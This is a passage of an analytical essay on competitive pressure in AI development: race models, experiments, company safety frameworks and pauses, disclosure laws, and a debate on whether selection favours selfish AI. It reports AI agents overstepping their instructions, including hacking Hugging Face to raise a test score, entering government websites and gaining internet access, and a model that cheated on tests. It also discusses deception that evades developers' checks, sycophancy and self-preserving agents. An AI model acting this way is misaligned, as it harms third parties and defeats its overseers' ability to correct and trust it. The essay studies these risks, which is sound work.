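The 2026 proposals for pacing call for developers to slow down so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a standstill to a maximum, and safety research advances at a steady speed below that maximum. There is no danger as long as neither firm gets ahead of safety research. Once either does, a disaster that ends both firms' profits could happen at any time.

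Suppose that at full speed a firm's progress raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety research moves at half that speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 5%. Slowing together therefore costs each firm 5 percentage points of growth a year, which is worth it to them only if racing would bring a risk of disaster above 5% a year. But a leader that slows alone loses 10 points a year, half of the growth from its own progress.

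With a constant risk, this gives three cases:

| Yearly risk of disaster while ahead of safety research | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race, and no lasting agreement to pace is possible |
| 5% to 10% | They race if they expect each other to race, and can pace if they expect each other to pace |
| Above 10% | They can pace, and endless racing no longer pays, because a leader gains by slowing even if its rival does not |

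The middle case is the most hopeful for voluntary pacing. Both firms would prefer to pace, and neither has to sacrifice anything if it trusts the other to respond. Faster safety research also helps, because firms then give up less growth to keep pace with it. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%.

In the first case, where the risk is 4% a year, both firms race and the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 33%. Few members of the public would accept that, but the firms in this model count only the profits they would lose, so they hold back only when the danger is large enough to threaten their own income.

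### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

AI companies usually have stronger models in their laboratories than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it, and the rival learns of the capability only at deployment. During the delay, a firm can pretend to pace itself while racing in secret. By the time the rival notices and starts racing, the first firm has a lead that the rival can't close, and it earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

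The delay an agreement can survive depends on the risk of disaster. If the same two firms discount future profits by 15% a year and the risk is 5.5% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing lasts only if each firm sees the other's progress within about a year. At 7%, the firms have more to lose from a race, so pacing survives a delay of more than four years. Pacing fails below 5% even if the firms are fully open, and above 10% it lasts even if they are secretive. Between 5% and 10%, firms would benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, report on their unreleased models.

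This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found it dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. The results differ because developers can do different things with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do, so it can use the information only to judge how much it would gain by being less safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other continually and can change speed at any time. The information makes their agreement enforceable because a firm that cheats can expect its rival to respond.

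A single announcement that two companies are equally advanced could therefore frighten both into spending less on safety, while regular measurements could help them keep a promise to slow down. The pretraining loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 might have either effect. The curves show how close the two companies are, but continued publication would also make it harder for either to speed up unnoticed.

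Monitoring does not always help, even when firms can respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both firms may race until disaster is certain. When each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, shortening the delay somewhat can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A very short delay solves the problem, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow almost at once.

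### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Two safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race ended at a random point after at least five rounds, and the player in front won 100 units.

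The winner could still lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, for example, a winner who had made unsafe choices in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk. Losers faced no risk of a setback, however often they had chosen unsafe development.

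In a nine-round race in the 60% version, two players who always chose safely would tie and earn 59 units each. If both always chose unsafely, each would earn about 27 on average. But a player whose rival always chose safely could win all 100 units with one unsafe choice, at a risk of less than 7%. As in Armstrong's model, even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, which makes the temptation to choose unsafely unusually strong.

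The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played either. People chose unsafe development more often in a 10% version, which the researchers added later, than in the other two. That was reasonable, since with so little risk two unsafe players would earn slightly more than two safe ones.

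Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals' choices. When a player had just chosen safe development and the rival had chosen unsafe, the odds that the player would choose unsafe next were over 80% higher than if the rival had also chosen safe. However, the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gave an increase of only about 33%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

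The paper takes its title from the claim that falling behind makes people reckless, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development next. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and stopped being significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Averaged over all situations, players in the lead were, if anything, slightly more reckless.

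Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increased recklessness. Its best-supported finding is that a rival's caution or recklessness made participants somewhat more likely to act the same way. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, in which each firm does what it expects the others to do.

### How language models play it

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and added races with up to five players. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices often differed greatly in how they responded to risk, to a rival's last move and to being behind. Adding players did not consistently make the language models more or less reckless, whereas more competitors usually increase the danger in the mathematical models.

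The language models probably did not always understand the game. Some could recite the rules but lost track of who was ahead or miscalculated what a choice was worth. Their choices also changed when the researchers did the arithmetic for them or relabelled the answers, although the game stayed the same. Pham and colleagues therefore warn against treating an unsafe choice in the game as a measure of how safe a model is. The results are even weaker evidence of how a company's managers would behave.

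### What if safety does not slow a developer down?

Nearly all of these models assume a positive alignment tax, meaning that safety slows a developer down. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, Han and colleagues make safe companies slower, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have firms divert resources from speed to safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* states the assumption explicitly.

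A small change to Armstrong's model shows how much safety depends on the size of the tax. Let a team's score be c − ts, where t is the tax. The second team must now reduce its safety by Δ/t to make up for the leader's advantage, so the leader can keep a safety level of Δ/(te), up to the maximum of 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and an enmity (e) of 1, a tax of 1 gives a safety level of 0.3, as before. Halving the tax doubles the safety level to 0.6, and a tax of 0.3 or less allows complete safety. If the tax is zero or negative, every team chooses complete safety however much it hates its rivals, because cutting safety would not help it win.

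Fudenberg and Koh's models avoid part of the problem, because firms in them choose only how fast to go. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a firm cannot speed it up or gain customers by making a safer model. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT sped up safety research and gained customers to some extent, and no race model described here would have predicted that companies would hurry to copy it.

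*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise concludes that fierce competition should lead companies to prevent many types of accident, since safety spending is hard to separate from spending on a better product. The paper makes an exception for rare catastrophes, and argues that leading companies neglect the research needed to prevent them. Its evidence includes reports that these companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Race models apply well to such tests, because the tests delay a release and don't benefit most customers.

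## What have AI companies done when safety or openness was costly?

Games and equations can only suggest how developers might behave under pressure. The developers' own record is now long enough to test two predictions.

Anthropic hopes to lead a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as making safety something on which AI companies compete. If this works, precautions that one company pays for should spread to its rivals. In a race to the bottom, precautions should instead weaken once they become expensive.

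### The spread of safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic said it would stop if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published a similar document, the Preparedness Framework, three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and most did.

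AI companies have copied some safety policies directly from competitors. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that two of its internal reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced how it chooses which dangers to track. Safeguards have spread too. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against its use for biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model would help. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

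This is the best evidence for a race to the top, but companies were partly responding to governments. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, and companies also made the Seoul promises to governments. Adopting a framework also demanded little of companies, since in 2023 no model was close to the thresholds that would have forced a company to stop.

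### What if a rival is less careful?

Exceptions to these promises spread in the same way. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI included a fuller version in April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk". OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. It must also judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

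The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than a rival's. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, a company at 90 whose rival was at 40 could drop to 41.

The first condition is stricter, and how much it allows depends on the danger. A terrorist who can already get help from one company's model gains little from a second model that is just as helpful, so relaxing safeguards against misuse might add little risk. But each misaligned model adds a separate chance of an accident. If five companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9%, and each company contributes equally to it. On a fair reading, the clause gives OpenAI hardly any room to relax its precautions against misalignment.

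Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to Time magazine, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. A company that is second, or thinks it is, would not have to delay. When companies are close together, each may honestly believe that another is ahead.

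In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced much of its promise to withhold potentially unsafe models with a promise to publish its own assessments of their risks. The main change, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding such a model if someone else has released one first. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company will publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic has also set itself safety goals, but these are not "hard commitments".

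This episode supports the pessimists' view. The company that started the race to the top concluded that it could not keep its strictest promise alone, and relaxed it while its rivals were close behind.

### Withheld models and paused training

Two months later Anthropic nevertheless held back its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding software flaws that criminals could have used it to break into computers around the world. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software first. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

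Anthropic gave up about two months of public sales of its best model and lost its lead in hacking ability in the meantime. It has not published an estimate of what this cost, but its revenue grew very fast that year, so it could afford the restraint.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, the company concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, while some training and testing of Astra continued under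 stricter security.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never paused development for safety before. A published rule can therefore influence a company even when following it is expensive, although OpenAI decided for itself what counted as following it. OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It said that its new monitoring system, which inspects a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers will not be charged for it. OpenAI has in effect accepted an alignment tax twice the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive. It covers the cost from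 its profits, so customers have no reason to leave.

OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought it could keep working on its most capable models without a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In June, Anthropic had called for a global pause in AI development. A company can consistently want everyone to stop while refusing to stop alone, but that position does not ease the competitive pressure on a rival that does stop.

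In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause followed cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission, and one in which a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and acknowledges that the stricter requirements are slowing releases.

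During that pause OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want, but also more likely to do things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company gave up any revenue the model would have earned before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in mid-November. Customers got some benefit from the delay, because the replacement cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests.

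OpenAI may have found it easier to pause than its rivals would have. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Chips not being used to train a new model can serve paying customers, if they are suitable for both jobs.

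The timing also reflects poorly on OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI held back only after the danger had become public and threatened its own business, as railroads and carmakers often did.

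### How much do developers tell the public?

Companies' restraint is hard to count, but since 2023 researchers have measured how much they disclose. A team led from Stanford University compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each yes. Some questions cover what went into a model, such as its training data, the workers who labelled that data and the computing used. Others cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, or what happens after release, such as who uses it and what harm it does.

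A developer gets the point for publishing the information, whatever it reveals, so the index measures disclosure, not safety or interpretability. A company could score well even if it disclosed that it had trained a dangerous model on stolen books. The table shows the six companies that appear in all three editions, published in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
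|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all developers scored | 37 | 58 | 40 |

The rise in 2024 looked like competition pushing developers to be more open. The researchers had searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked developers to submit reports, and the average developer revealed something new on about 17 of the 100 questions. Developers evidently had plenty of information they could release without giving up much, once they knew they would be ranked.

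Scores then fell in 2025, partly because the questions were harder and secretive companies such as xAI, which scored 14, were added. But Meta and OpenAI, the two most open of these six companies in 2023, had also become the two least open. Developers are most secretive about their training data, the computing they use and the effects of their models after release. Disclosing the data and computing could help a competitor, and disclosing the effects could help someone who wants to sue.

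IBM scored 95 in the same edition, so a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers and auditors ask where a model came from. The leading developers mostly score in the middle. The researchers suspect these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain nothing from a high one.

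### Why companies hide their models' reasoning

Disclosing a model's chain of thought has become especially sensitive. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning. Its stated reasons included keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring and preserving a competitive advantage.

Competitors can use a model's written reasoning for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere collected 1,000 difficult questions and the reasoning a Google model had written to answer them. They trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on them for 26 minutes, using 16 chips. The open model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. The computing cost less than $50, far less than Google had spent on the model that wrote the reasoning.

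Competition first pushed companies towards openness, then away from it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download and that showed its full reasoning. Users enjoyed reading the reasoning, and within weeks OpenAI was showing more detailed summaries of its models' reasoning. In May, Google replaced the raw reasoning in its Gemini models with summaries, despite complaints from programmers who had been using it to find mistakes. Anthropic, which had shown Claude's full reasoning in February, also switched to summaries. In 2026 it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training.

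Customers valued seeing the reasoning, but the risk that a rival would use it to copy the model cheaply outweighed that. Developers can still show it to outside evaluators who promise to keep it confidential, as OpenAI did when METR examined GPT-5. This protects the company's investment and makes the evaluators' judgement much better informed. Everyone else has to trust the evaluators, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports concern that some of them have close ties to the industry and share its funders.

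### What disclosure laws require

Laws now require some disclosure, whether or not developers find it profitable. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. In the European Union, developers must publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report incidents to regulators.

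These laws partly fix a problem that Anthropic's 2026 revision exposed, which is that a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it worries about rivals. The laws require companies to keep publishing a framework. Anthropic meets the legal requirements through a separate compliance document, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries industry news.

The laws leave much of the content to developers, however. California requires a developer to follow its own safety framework but sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can comply by promising little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, but neither California nor New York requires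 them to show users a model's raw reasoning.

### The calls for pacing

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted governments to do more than require reports. In July, 1,386 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories said each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". In early September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

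In an essay published that weekend, Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He wrote that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how misaligned agents could behave as a group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

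The essay proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check training as well as finished models. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step means giving up some secrecy and accepting some inconvenience, but it does not by itself slow the company down. Under the proposal, developers would make the larger sacrifice of slowing down only jointly.

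*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed within a day that development should slow. Connor Martin, the expert it interviews, thinks the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down if it were sure the others wouldn't take advantage. Investors pushed against slowing down, and shares in AI companies fell after the announcements. Companies that agree to limit their output may also break competition law, which is why Amodei wanted the government's help.

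On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Outside evaluation had spread from one company's promise to an agreement among six in little more than two weeks. But the accord is voluntary, and Amodei called it only "a start". Gan points out that it has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

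Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Meanwhile OpenAI, still seeking a shared rule, proposed on 30 November that developers stop at agreed capability levels until they could show that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not set the first level or the standard for passing the check, according to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and these details would determine who has to stop.

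### Are the leading companies protecting themselves?

Critics suspect a commercial motive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, erode their commercial advantage. Safety rules often favour large companies. A testing programme that costs $50 million a year would cost Anthropic less than 0.1% of its revenue at its recent rate, but would cost a start-up that earns $100 million half of its revenue.

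The charge fits some rules better than others. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Amodei supports, hold back foreign rivals and cost American developers nothing directly. California's law exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties, so it does little to protect the leaders from start-ups. A limit on the speed of the most advanced research would hurt the leaders most, because it would let everyone behind them catch up. Amodei wants to avoid that outcome, and argues that coordinating the pace of research need not sacrifice the companies' commercial advantage or America's lead. The critics have a point here, because keeping that lead while slowing down would mean holding back the followers as well.

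OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain as self-protection, because they cost the company money and imposed nothing on its rivals. The warnings could also be both profitable and true.

If cheaper competitors ignored safety altogether, they would strengthen both the case for relaxing safeguards and the case for regulation. For years, most of them published almost nothing about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column on China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer.

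In the autumn of 2026 several Chinese companies changed course. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. Chinese officials had just announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, so these companies may have been preparing for regulation as much as copying American practice. Moonshot made the most expensive choice by deliberately weakening the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although some customers would have paid for them and rivals were selling models that had them.

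## Does natural selection favour selfish AI systems?

Moonshot could weaken its model's hacking abilities because the company decides which version to copy and sell. Hendrycks thinks competition will make such decisions matter less and less. He expects that even if some developers build AI systems that put human interests first, others will build systems that don't, and those will spread faster.

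The argument's two premises are that natural selection may become the main influence on which AI systems survive and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

### The conditions for natural selection

Evolution does not require genes. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs wherever three conditions hold, and Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all of them.

The first condition is variation. A bank, an army and a hospital will each adapt AI agents to their own purposes and set them different limits, so there will be many kinds of agent. The second is retention, which means that later systems resemble earlier ones, as they do whenever a developer modifies an existing model, imitates a rival's or reuses old training data. The third is differential fitness, which means that some systems spread more widely than others, for whatever reason. Web browsers went through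 the same process. Chrome added features that people liked, Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology underlying Chrome.

These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists musical genres, legal systems and car designs among the things that evolve in this sense, and accepts that most of them pose no threat. AI agents are different because they can act on their own and might eventually no longer need people.

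### The Price equation

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is fitness, and a bar marks an average. The first term represents selection. It contains Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term represents changes in transmission, measured as the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by the parents' fitness.

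To apply the equation to the two companies that began with half the market each, let z be 1 for the opaque system and 0 for the interpretable one. The average of z is then the opaque system's share. The systems' fitnesses are 1.05 and 1.00, which average 1.025, and the covariance between z and fitness is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.0125. If each system's successor is of the same kind, the second term is zero. The opaque share therefore rises by 0.0125 / 1.025, or about 1.2 percentage points, in one release.

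The second term measures the effect of deliberate redesign. If developers made about 2.4% of the opaque systems' successors interpretable at each release, the two terms would cancel and the shares would stay equal, but somebody would have to keep paying for the redesign.

The equation holds for any population, so it cannot show by itself that AI will become selfish. Hendrycks also needs a reason why selfishness would increase fitness.

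### Why selfish systems might spread

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. It does not require any intentions. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene for sparing all cubs would soon die out.

AI agents with weaker constraints might gain a similar advantage because they have more options. Suppose one company tells its customs agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. On each of 20 shipments a year, a false declaration would save $5,000 but carry a 5% chance of a $50,000 fine. The second agent gains an average of $2,500 per shipment, or $50,000 a year, and does everything else as well as the first. If the chance of a fine were 10%, the advantage would disappear. Extra options therefore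 help only when enforcement is weak and customers do not avoid companies that use such agents.

Agents that are hard to remove may also outlast the others. A company can switch off an agent that handles one task more easily than one that runs its payroll, orders and accounts. Hendrycks calls this self-preserving behaviour, and it can become more common even if no agent is trying to survive.

This definition of selfishness is very broad. Hendrycks applies it to an AI system that takes over a task and leaves people jobless, and to one that helps developers build models that perform better but are harder to interpret. By that standard, selfish systems have already spread. Deceiving owners and seizing power is far more extreme behaviour, and evidence of job losses or less interpretable models does little to show that AI systems will engage in it.

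### Why kinship and reciprocity may not protect people

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and worker bees die defending the hive. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind such behaviour would do little for humans and might harm them.

One mechanism is kinship. A gene for helping relatives can spread if r × b > c, where r is how closely the two animals are related, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the loss to the helper. Full siblings have an r of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the loss. Between people and AI systems r is practically zero, so no benefit would be large enough. But copies of the same model are nearly identical, so this mechanism would favour copies that help each other.

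Reciprocity works between strangers only if each has something to offer. Humans seldom cooperate with ravens, and Hendrycks expects AI systems far more capable than people to have as little reason to cooperate with us. For now people have plenty to offer, since they own the computers, pay for the electricity and decide which models to run, so his argument applies only if they lose that control.

Hendrycks is more hopeful about well-designed incentives, internal restraints that work like a conscience, and institutions that make cooperation pay.

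### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But they argue that little follows from this, because a process can meet the conditions and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who ranks evolving populations by how Darwinian they are. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit their traits from one or two parents, copying is accurate but imperfect, and changes are mostly small.

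AI development differs on several of these counts. Developers copy ideas from competitors as well as from their own earlier models, so lineages mix. They also replace whole designs at once. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" in these conditions, but copying between lineages can also spread unwanted traits, as it does when bacteria of different species exchange genes for antibiotic resistance.

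The more important difference is that people direct the process. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they choose which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which humans control an animal's reproduction. Breeders have made many dog breeds meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. The first term of the Price equation is therefore negative for aggression in these dogs, though it may be positive in the wild.

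Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. A broad sense, which includes breeding, is enough to establish that AI evolves, but the prediction that AI will become selfish depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They argue that people have so far decided which AI systems to develop and release, and will probably reject systems that seem selfish or deceitful. OpenAI did something like this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

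However, Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI systems can be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Such systems would be fully domesticated because humans would control their reproduction.

### Can companies choose freely?

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argued that people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices reflect market pressure. If a manager adopts a less constrained agent only because a rival has done so, it makes little difference that a human made the decision.

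In reply, Boudry and Friederich point to the safety records of aviation and nuclear power. That answer depends on AI companies facing similar regulation, liability and demand for safety.

Boudry has since argued, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that a market with many buyers and developers should be less likely to converge on one dangerous type of AI. Boudry compares this to the breeding of dogs and medieval crops, which no central authority planned. Thousands of people made their own choices, and because they wanted different things, they produced many different breeds.

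This argument works for traits on which buyers disagree, but it is less convincing when nearly all of them want the same thing and a harmful trait comes with it. Breeders of meat chickens competed to supply birds that grew quickly, and the birds often had trouble walking, even though nobody wanted lame chickens and breeders controlled every generation. The persistence that made GPT-6.1 Astra attractive to customers also came with a harmful side effect, and a developer with less money than OpenAI might have released the model anyway.

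### Systems that only appear useful

People choosing between AI systems, like breeders, can select only for what they observe. Hendrycks notes that an AI system can spread because it appears useful, even if it isn't. When people reward a model for answers they believe are true, they also reward false answers that match their own mistakes. OpenAI's users similarly preferred a more flattering version of ChatGPT.

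Boudry would still call that domestication, comparing it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. The harm comes from human motives, so there is no need to call the product itself selfish. That is a reasonable point about the cause, but it does not reduce the harm, and competition can favour a misaligned product whether or not the process is called Darwinian.

Deception is a more serious objection to the comparison with dogs. A system that understood how people were selecting it could behave well until it was released. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish to have something to hide, so the objection assumes what it is meant to explain. For natural selection to be responsible, systems would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They see no compelling reason to expect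 that. They admit that deception might arise in other ways, and that if it led to disaster, it would be "a small consolation" that natural selection was not to blame.

Selfish AI systems could in principle build up gradually even if developers respond to them. Suppose selfish systems would spread 10% faster than honest ones, but developers withdraw every selfish system they detect. They catch half of those that misbehave openly and 5% of those that misbehave only when nobody is checking. The openly selfish systems then have a fitness of 1.10 × 0.50, or 0.55, and almost disappear. The hidden ones have a fitness of 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045, compared with 1 for honest systems. After 20 releases, the ratio of hidden selfish systems to honest ones would be 2.4 times its starting value, even though developers had seen open misbehaviour decline. If they caught 10% of the hidden systems instead of 5%,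 the ratio would fall.

This example doesn't require any system to plan its own survival, so it avoids the charge of circularity. But it assumes that some systems are already selfish, that selfishness gives them an advantage and that hidden misbehaviour survives retraining.

Boudry doubts that today's models deceive anyone in the relevant sense. They learned from human writing, so in a story about a rogue AI they produce what a rogue AI would say. Developers also retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception puts a model at a disadvantage. Heylighen similarly argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that language models take their goals from users' requests and lack the drive to survive that evolution gave living things. Both arguments give reason to doubt that AI systems desire power, but less reason to doubt that agents will cause harm while pursuing a goal somebody gave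 them, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score.

### Evolvable AI

The debate resumed in April 2026, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. They consider systems whose components, learning methods and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

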